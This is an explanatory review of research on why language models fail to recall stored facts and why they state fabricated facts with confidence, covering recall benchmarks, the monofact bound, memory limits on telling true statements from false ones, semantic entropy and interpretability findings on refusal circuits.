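A fact counts as encoded if it is graded above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It counts as known only if it is graded above 0.5 on all four recall questions. "Thinking" means the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and recalled directly | 72.2% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
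| Encoded, recalled only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Encoded but not recalled | 10.9% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Not encoded, but answered with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither encoded nor answered | 1.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Facts the models had encoded but could not recall without thinking (the second and third rows combined) made up 25.8% of the total for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. (Calderon and colleagues give the range as 25–33% in their introduction and 26–34% in their results.) In the Gemma family, the larger model had encoded far more facts than the smaller one, but facts it had encoded and couldn't recall also made up more of the total (31.6% compared with 13.0%).

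The gap is large partly because of the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each recall question, and the results were independent, it would pass all four for about 72% of the facts (0.92⁴). GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order in the article and 74% when the order was reversed, but only about 65% in both directions. Someone who asked questions only in the article's order would see failures on about 17% of the encoded facts.

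Reverse questions were harder only when the models had to produce the answer themselves. When they could choose from four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but had trouble recalling it in reverse.

### Popularity and recall

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

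| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

Multiplying the two rows shows that the model could directly recall about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded both groups equally well, the gap would have shrunk only from about 24 points to 21. All the frontier models showed this pattern. In the smallest Gemma models, popularity had a large effect on encoding too, so the low accuracy on rare facts in 2022 may well have reflected missing knowledge.

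Calderon and colleagues took several steps to reduce the chance that the strongest models were guessing the rare facts from the article rather than having stored them. They chose answers that should be hard to guess, made sure the article text did not contain them, and turned off thinking in the encoding tests so that models couldn't reason their way to an answer. The smallest Gemma model passed these tests for only 14% of the facts, so the text usually isn't enough to guess the answer.

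But a stronger model can make better guesses from the same text. The median excerpt has 100 words, which may be enough to narrow down a date or a place. Testing the models on similar articles written after their training ended would show how often they can guess the answer. Without that baseline, 95–98% is best read as an upper estimate of what the models had stored.

The facts are also less rare than "long tail" suggests. All of them come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data, and Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. Even a page with few visitors may have many copies across the web. The results therefore don't show that a model has stored 95% of the facts found only in one local newspaper or on one personal website.

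*LUMOS* (2026) tested models on entities that appear only once in a known training corpus. (The share of facts that appear only once, the monofact rate, also matters for the theory of why models must make errors.) Given four options, models with 7 billion parameters chose the right answer 54% of the time and models with 32 billion did so 68% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. But they couldn't reliably produce the answers themselves. Models can do well on multiple-choice questions by ruling out implausible options, so these scores don't show that they had stored more than half of the facts.

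### What thinking changes

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of facts they had not encoded. It helped most with rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for the least popular group and 11.3 points for the most popular.

With thinking, these models also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts. More varied answers would make it more likely that one of them was right, but more variation alone can't explain the greater consistency. The Gemma models, which the researchers merely prompted to think step by step, became less consistent.

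*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied why thinking helps with simple factual questions, which need no chain of reasoning. The researchers compared the same models with thinking on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2% and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%, so the extra computation helps even when the text has no useful content. However, no amount of filler helped as much as real thinking when the model had up to 100 attempts.

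The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. This helped more than filler of a similar length. For example, when they asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model gave a wrong name. With filler, it named the seventh king. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra.

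Neighbouring facts can therefore help a model recall the right answer as well as supply a wrong one. When the model answered with the seventh king, it appears to have substituted a neighbour for the correct answer, the tenth. Yet a list of neighbours that included the seventh king led it to the tenth. The articles in WikiProfile's encoding tests may work in the same way, because they surround the missing fact with related ones.

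The related facts come from the model itself, so they can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them using the same model with access to web search:

| Final answers that were right | All stated facts correct | At least one stated fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller, but attempts with false facts still did worse, so invented facts probably harm the final answer. Inserting false facts would be a stronger test, since a model that is close to recalling the answer may also be more likely to get the related facts right.

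In a simulation, using only attempts whose stated facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are modest, and the method requires a way to check the facts.

### Errors that persist and errors that come and go

Another way to look for stored facts is to vary how the question is asked. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If at least one version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion, because the model seemed to have access to the fact. If none did, they called it a confabulation. They grouped questions separately if the model never answered correctly but sometimes admitted uncertainty.

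| Share of errors | Answer-only instructions | With an added option to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent (confabulation) | 36% | 4% |
| Intermittent (semantic illusion) | 62% | 64% |
| Admitted uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

These figures come from two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Most persistent errors moved to the third group when the models could express uncertainty. The intermittent share could not fall, because one right answer to any version of the question puts an error in that group. The table therefore doesn't show that models fail to express uncertainty about facts they can access.

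The persistent share is an upper bound on how many facts the models could not access, because another wording might still elicit some of them. But one right answer can be luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would have a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. Answers to reworded questions are not independent, which lowers this figure, but the models still answered the typical intermittent question correctly in only 13–17% of its wordings. Some of the errors on these questions probably involve facts that the model never stored.

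Separating intermittent errors from persistent ones still helps in choosing a remedy. Uncertainty-based methods that tried to correct errors fixed about 30% of the intermittent ones they detected and 4% of the persistent ones. Only methods that used outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the persistent errors, about 20%.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied where in an answer recall fails. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, much as one might say "Charles" to help someone remember "Charles Darwin". Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy.

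The cue also reveals part of the answer, since far fewer people are called Charles than could have written a book. To account for this, Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong first tokens that fitted the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right ones with more confidence, which suggests that they recognised them. But trying different first tokens when the right one was unknown helped little, because the models usually ranked their own wrong start higher.

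*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can help a model reliably recall facts it previously got right only rarely, by rewarding those rare correct answers. This requires the model to produce the right answer at least occasionally before training.

### Filling a gap or blocking a fact

If a model has stored a fact but can't recall it, a neighbour may be blocking access to it rather than filling a gap.

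As with overshadowing, the matrix memory can hold a fact and still return a neighbour's answer if it stored that answer more often. Suppose it has stored Cal's home town once and Ana's three times, and the vectors for Cal and Ana have a similarity of 0.5. A question about Cal then gives his own town a score of 1 and Ana's a score of 1.5.

If added context changes the query vector so that its similarity is 0.9 to Cal and 0.2 to Ana, Cal's town scores 0.9 and Ana's scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The answer is now right, even though the memory hasn't changed. This could explain why rare facts are harder to recall, and why a list of related facts or the start of an article can help a model recall them.

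A controlled experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) supports part of this account. The researchers further trained models on pairs of candidates, only one of which fitted the question, and varied how often each appeared with the relevant facts. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, more exposure to the wrong candidate shifted the model's preference towards it. The effect varied widely in size, with an average slope of 0.054 for a Llama model and 0.531 for a Ministral model.

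Other evidence suggests that blocking by a neighbour is not the usual cause of failed recall. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that Llama 2 7B could give in response to one wording but not another. They read off the most likely word at each layer of the model. On average, the right answer was the most likely word at some layer in 78% of successful attempts but only 31% of failed ones. In some failures, the right answer ranked first before later layers suppressed it, as blocking would predict, but more often it never ranked first at any layer.

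Failed attempts didn't always produce a neighbour's answer. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but a differently worded prompt about his professional field produced the reply that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". The new wording made a different kind of reply more likely, and no competing fact was involved.

The evidence that models fail to recall facts they have encoded is stronger than the evidence that neighbours block recall. WikiProfile's published results show whether answers were right or wrong, but not whether the wrong ones belonged to similar people or things. They also don't test whether facts are harder to recall when their subjects have many close neighbours. A test could compare facts from equally popular pages about subjects with many close neighbours and subjects with few. If close neighbours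 block recall, the first group should have more facts that the model has encoded but can't recall.

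## Why a model fitted to text must invent some facts

A model that stored its training text perfectly and never confused nearby examples could still make things up, because no text contains every fact. How often this has to happen depends on how much the text leaves out, which statisticians can estimate from the text itself.

### Estimating what a sample missed

Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of three other people once each, in their obituaries. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next mention will be of someone new by taking the share of mentions that are of people mentioned only once, which here is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Alan Turing came up with the idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

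We can see why the estimate works by removing one of the ten mentions at random and checking whether the same person appears in the other nine. The person doesn't appear if they were mentioned only once, which has a probability of 3/10. The removed mention comes from the same source as the next one will, so this is a fair test of how often a mention brings up someone new. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n mentions, whatever the distribution.

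This share is the monofact rate. It is calculated by dividing by the number of mentions, not the number of different facts. The three people from the obituaries account for 30% of the mentions but 60% of the people.

Even in a collection of text the size of the web, many items may appear only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives two reasons. Developers try to remove duplicates from training text, and in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share that appears once stays about the same as the collection grows.

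### A minimum rate of invention

Kalai and Vempala used the Good-Turing estimate to prove a minimum hallucination rate. They worked with "factoids", which are arbitrary, plausible claims that may be true or false. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the model writes without a prompt.
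- Each document contains at most one factoid.
- Every factoid in the training data is true, and every true factoid has some chance of appearing.
- False factoids far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all factoids absent from it are equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected probability of appearing in text.

Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, but the last one makes it harder, and the result depends on it. Under that assumption, even someone who had read every training document couldn't tell whether a claim missing from those documents was true. This is reasonable for claims about what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for sums, which follow rules, and for people who eat the same lunch every day.

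The result also involves calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this to text by grouping all factoids that the model produces with the same probability, then comparing that probability with the group's average probability in real text. Miscalibration is the total difference across all groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gives every factoid the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

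With 99% confidence, for n training documents,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 6.2/√n

Some of the probability in real text falls on claims that are missing from the training data, and the monofact rate estimates how much. A calibrated model must give about the same share to unseen claims. Nearly all possible unseen claims are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that share goes to false claims.

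The bound therefore applies to facts the model has never seen. The one-off facts are used only to measure how many unseen facts there are, and a model could recall every one-off fact correctly and still hallucinate at the minimum rate. Hallucinating about unseen facts is a different problem from failing to learn or recall rare facts that are in the training text.

Kalai and Vempala also show that their minimum hallucination rate cannot be raised much in general. They describe a program that memorises all the training facts. With a probability equal to the monofact rate, it outputs a random claim that is not among them, and otherwise it repeats a random training fact. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. For facts that nearly always appear several times, such as publication titles, the minimum is close to zero, so errors about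 them need another explanation.

### The birthday example

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A base model has completed only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

The 2024 formula can't produce this figure. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from. Birthdays also violate the assumption that unseen claims are equally likely to be true, because a person whose birthday is known can't have another.

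Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a version for questions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list. "I don't know" also counts as valid, and the training data may contain it. With 99% confidence, for N training examples about birthdays,

error rate ≥ monofact rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, a monofact rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples, the minimum is only about 8%. The 20% figure is therefore the limit for very large collections. It is also an average that assumes questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so people who ask mostly about obscure lives would see more errors.

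### Writing answers and judging them

The bound for questions follows from a more general result that links writing statements to judging whether a statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues released this result in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The judging test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half of errors, drawn uniformly from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. If there are E plausible errors, one labels a statement valid when the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. Then

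error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The **error rate** is the probability that the model writes a false statement.
- The **misclassification rate** is the share of the test that the model's probabilities get wrong.
- **V** is the number of valid statements. V/E is small if there are many ways to be wrong for every way to be right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that real text gives to the same statements.

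One of the two kinds of mistake the proof considers is a false statement above the threshold. The model writes such a statement with probability greater than 1/E, but the statement accounts for only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

If valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of m in real text, they make up m/2 of the test. When δ is small, the model also gives a total of about m to everything below the threshold. At most V/E of that can go to valid statements, because there are at most V of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to false statements.

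For a single person whose birthday the model never learned, V is 1 and E is 364. Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test classifies every date as invalid, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The minimum error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

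Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor would improve its score, and training would normally have made this simple change already. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But the plots cover multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to check than free text.

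The inequality applies to any cause of misclassification, not only missing facts. A trigram model, for example, chooses each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next word in each, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that any such model is wrong at least half the time on this pair of prompts. The bigram model that attached film years to the wrong films had the same defect. The inequality also covers problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

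### Tests on film records and biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in models small enough that they could measure every term. They took film records from IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some records more often than others to set the monofact rate, drew 10,000 records for each training set and fitted bigram models.

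As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A calibrated model would have ended near 100%. The bigram models stayed below that because their miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows.

Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. They counted some of the training records an extra time, which changed the model without changing the monofact rate. With training sets of 5,000 records, repeating 312 of them (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases while miscalibration rose. When they repeated all the records, the effect disappeared, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

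A bigram model trained once on each of the two invented film records, Ana's from 1999 and Ben's from 2004, produces false records half the time. If Ana's record counts ten times, the model starts with Ana with probability 10/11 and, independently, ends with 1999 with probability 10/11. The two true records now have a combined probability of (100 + 1)/121, or 83%, so the false share drops to 17%. The model makes fewer mistakes because it repeats Ana's record more often, not because it has learned which year belongs to which film. Ben's true record has fallen from 25% of the output to less than 1%.

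The researchers also fine-tuned four older transformers on invented biographies. For T5-small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Hallucinations in freely written biographies fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the change, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without repetition.

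In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure may not apply to them. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating the one-off facts would work better than repeating a random selection, but they did not test this. They also warn that a model may output the repeated facts where they don't belong.

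### Saying anything new

Miscalibration lowers the bound, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. A model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

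Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. Pick any unseen statement that the model might produce. All unseen statements have the same chance q of being true, so the expected number of true ones among them is qU. This can't exceed K, so q is at most K/U, and the chosen statement is false with a probability of at least

1 − K/U

With a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, that is 99.9%.

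This alone would allow a hallucination rate of one in a trillion, so Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With probability 1 − c, the false share of the model's new statements is at least 1 − K/(cU). In the same example, setting c to 1% means that, with 99% confidence, at least 90% of the model's new statements are false. This formula does not include the size of the training set. But the version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that rests on the same two assumptions has an error term that grows with the training set until the bound is useless, which left open the possibility that more data would eventually solve the problem. More data can still help by reducing how often the model says something new.

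The theorem rules out getting arbitrary facts right by luck. Many of the new sentences that real models write are still true, because they restate a known fact or follow from several. The theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true does not hold for these sentences.

In one of the accompanying experiments, n-gram models were trained on invented records of people, and every new record they produced was false. Models that used at least three previous words rarely produced a new record, so they rarely hallucinated. In another experiment, Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged invalid closely tracked the share that were new. However, that question mostly tests whether a text is coherent, so a fluent review of a product that doesn't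 exist would pass.

### The cost of rejecting false statements

The monofact bound relies on facts that are missing from the training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* removes this cause of error by treating every statement outside the training data as false. A model could then be perfect by memorising the true statements and rejecting everything else, so any errors come from a lack of memory.

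Computer scientists know this task from Bloom filters, which are compact data structures for checking whether an item is on a list. A Bloom filter accepts everything on the list, but it also accepts a fraction e of everything else. If true statements are rare and follow no pattern, the least memory that any such system can use is

log₂(1/e) bits per fact

The formula follows from a counting argument. A filter in a given state accepts a fraction e of all statements, so the chance that it accepts every statement on a list of n random ones is eⁿ. The filter therefore needs about 1/eⁿ possible states for one of them to accept every statement on a given list, and telling that many states apart takes n × log₂(1/e) bits.

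Phone numbers are a good example of facts without a pattern. Suppose a person could have any of ten million numbers:

| False statements accepted | Bits per fact | Wrong numbers accepted for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001% | 23.3 | 1 |

Halving the error rate takes one more bit for every fact. Even at a rate of 0.01%, about 1,000 wrong numbers look just as good as the right one. Getting down to a single wrong number takes 23.3 bits, as much as writing out the number itself.

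### Why the false statements get high confidence

The theorem shows that a model short of memory would waste some of it by being unsure about everything. It covers a model that gives each statement a confidence x between 0 and 1 and is penalized −ln x for a true statement and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. For a given amount of memory, the best strategy is to give all true statements the same high confidence, give a fraction q of false statements that same confidence, and give the remaining false statements zero.

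Intermediate scores don't help. If a false statement has a confidence score of 0.4 and no true statement ever does, the memory already contains enough information to tell that statement from the true ones. The model could lower the false statement's score to zero, reducing the penalty without using more memory. Only false statements that the model can't tell from true ones should keep a positive score, and they must have the same score as the true statements.

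The amount of memory alone determines q, through the same formula as before. With 6.6 bits per fact, q is 1%. If training shows true and false statements equally often, the best shared confidence is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. This is accurate for the training mixture, in which 99% of the statements given that confidence are true, but it is badly wrong for one person's phone number, because 100,000 wrong numbers get the same confidence as the right one.

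To test the prediction, the researchers trained two-layer transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, most other strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the memorised ones. The scores contained about 12% more information per string than the theoretical minimum for the same penalties. When training put more weight on recognising the memorised strings, the models also accepted more strings outside that set.

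They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, which identify books. Across 12 runs, the model used 14–22% more information than the minimum. Its earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs, whose structure it might already have learned.

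These experiments gave the model very little memory. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits per parameter in the transformers trained from scratch. A large model has far more capacity, but the researchers argue that grammar, reasoning and common knowledge also take up that capacity and improve predictions more, so the share left for arbitrary facts may be small. The size of that share in a frontier model is unknown.

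### Where neighbours come in

The two main arguments lead to the same kind of error from different starting points:

| | Missing facts | Limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| What the model lacks | Facts absent from the training text | Room to tell true statements from false ones |
| If memory were unlimited | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| If the text contained every fact | Errors disappear | Errors remain |
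| Requires a calibrated model | Yes | No |

Neither argument depends on how similar statements are to one another. Kalai and Vempala's memorising program picks its false claims at random from everything it has not seen. A filter can likewise reach the memory limit by scrambling statements with a random function, so that the false ones it accepts don't particularly resemble the true ones. A model could therefore hallucinate at the minimum rate through forced guessing alone, although blending facts can also produce such errors.

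But the theorems only count false statements, while the interpolation explanation tries to predict which ones a model will produce. Both can describe the same errors. In the bigram models, for example, the false film records that the monofact bound counts were all splices.

The prediction about crowding goes beyond the theory. In the theory, two collections of arbitrary facts with the same monofact rate have the same minimum error rate, whether their subjects are all alike or all different. If facts with many close neighbours have higher error rates than equally rare facts with few, missing data can't explain the difference.

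The theory is weakest where nearby training examples help predict which unseen claims are true. If most people in Paris speak French, "Raul speaks French" is much more likely to be true than "Raul speaks Finnish", even if neither sentence was in the training data. Kalai and Vempala allow for some of this with a number r, which limits how many times likelier than average any unseen claim can be and multiplies the third term of their bound. With a million false claims for every true one, that term is 0.0003 when r is 1 and 0.3 when r is 1,000. The larger value exceeds a monofact rate of 20%, so in that case the bound no longer guarantees that the model will fabricate anything.

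Real facts often have this kind of structure. The best models that Hron and colleagues trained on the Knowledge Graph correctly answered about half of the questions on unseen facts, which would be impossible if those facts were arbitrary. Borrowing from neighbours can thus bring a model's error rate on structured facts below the minimum for arbitrary ones. For facts without structure, such as birthdays, borrowing is no better than guessing at random.

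### Could the model abstain?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a model can say "I don't know" instead. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

Their inequality allows for this through δ. Suppose every birthday question in the training text is followed by a date, and a model always abstains. The model makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the text, so δ is 1 and the minimum falls to zero. The "must" in the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper therefore applies to models that imitate text faithfully. Further training can free a model from this requirement by making it imitate the text less faithfully, but many tests used to guide that training score a lucky guess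 higher than an abstention.

Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent fabrication. If half of the birthday questions in the text were answered "I don't know", a model that fitted the text well would tend to abstain about half the time and give a date the other half. The pretraining objective does not link the abstentions to the dates the model lacks.

To abstain at the right moments, a model has to recognise which facts it has learned. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* shows that this takes a lot of memory. With 6.6 bits per fact, a system can accept every true statement while also accepting 1% of the false ones. If it is allowed to reject half of the true statements, it can use the same memory to accept only 0.0025% of the false ones. For phone numbers, that reduces the wrong candidates from 100,000 to 250 per person, but the system then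 declines half of the questions it could have answered.

A stricter confidence threshold applied after training can't improve on this trade-off and may do much worse. If the model has reached the best solution for the confidence penalties, its true statements and its accepted false ones all have the same score, so any threshold keeps both or rejects both. The database in Kalai and colleagues' example avoids the problem because it stores every entry exactly and can check whether an answer is there.

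## Why the fabrication is stated with confidence

These theorems don't address how confident a model sounds. A model that has to put some probability on dates it never saw could still introduce each one with "I'm guessing". DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai without any such warning, even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its words, how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or the tone of its reply. A model can assign well-calibrated probabilities to its words and still sound far too sure.

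A model that has learned nothing about a woman's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated. But the user reads "She was born on 15 June." The uncertainty appears only in the model's probabilities, which most users never see.

The confident tone comes from the training text. Someone who writes down a birthday normally knows it, so that text contains many flat statements of birthdays and few that end in "I think". A model that imitates this text well will write a flat statement whether or not it has stored the date.

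The spread of answers to a repeated question can reflect the model's probabilities. If the program draws each word at random according to its probability, a model with 365 equally likely dates will rarely give the same one twice. But many systems can run with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. The same date then comes back every time, even if its probability was barely above 1/365, so a repeated answer is evidence of high probability only when the program draws words at random.

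Some tests instead ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. On one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, most models had calibration errors above 70%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible error if it is always right.

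### Grouping answers by meaning

Word probabilities have another weakness as a sign of doubt. "Lima", "He's from Lima" and "Cal comes from Lima, Peru" share the probability of a single answer, so each can look unlikely even if the model has no other town to offer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method has three steps:

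1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Add up the probability p of each group, or simply take its share of the answers, and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is zero if all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread out. For ten answers to a question about Cal's home town, it could come out like this:

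| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Lima every time, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Lima 4 times, Oslo 3, Quito 2, Madrid 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different towns | 2.30 |

Entropy calculated over the exact wordings would be 2.30 for the first row too, which would make a firm answer look like a wild guess.

The method fails when a model repeats the same error. If Cal comes from Oslo, all ten answers in the first row are wrong, yet their entropy is still zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They call these confabulations, which is confusing because Kim and colleagues later use the same word for errors that persist.

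Semantic entropy should catch guesses from the prior, because they scatter, but it should often miss an answer borrowed from a single dominant neighbour. The matrix memory that had never stored Cal gave Ana's home town, Lima, a probability of 99% when Ana was the only close neighbour and there were few other candidates. If ten samples were drawn from that memory, the chance that all ten would be Lima is over 90%.

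### How many errors repeat

The simplest version of the idea uses two samples. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first one. Otherwise it abstained. The share of wrong answers follows from the scores they published:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
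|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

About a third of the wrong answers survived for the first three models, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions, so it may have dropped its least certain guesses and kept the errors it makes consistently. Some wrong answers may also have survived because the model judged two different answers to be the same. But wrong answers drawn at random from hundreds of possibilities would almost never agree, so many of the surviving errors must come from a strong preference for a particular false answer. The figures don't show whether that preference came from a nearby training example, from false text in the training data or from an answer that is common for such questions.

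The check also reduced each model's correct answers by 3 to 13 points, because a model that has learned a fact weakly may give it in only one of two attempts.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Chat models sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must separate the questions they answer from the ones they don't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. In Gemma 2 models, they found some features that respond to names the model can recall facts about and others that respond to names it can't. The same features made this distinction for people, films, cities and songs.

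When they artificially raised the "unknown" feature, the chat model declined questions about famous people, and when they raised the "known" feature, it invented details about people who don't exist. The features came from the base model, before any chat training. So pretraining had already produced a signal of familiarity, and later training connected it to refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default, but a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the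 model said that he plays chess.

The same suppression can happen by accident when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. This example shows how two faults can combine. The familiar name switched off the refusal, and the model then made what looks like a neighbour substitution, giving a related paper in place of the missing fact.

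This is a reason to expect confident errors particularly about moderately well-known subjects. The model still refuses to answer when it doesn't recognize a person's name, and it has usually learned the fact when the person is very famous. Moderately well-known people have names that appear often in the training data, but their dissertation titles rarely do. Kalai, who has written many papers, may be one of them.

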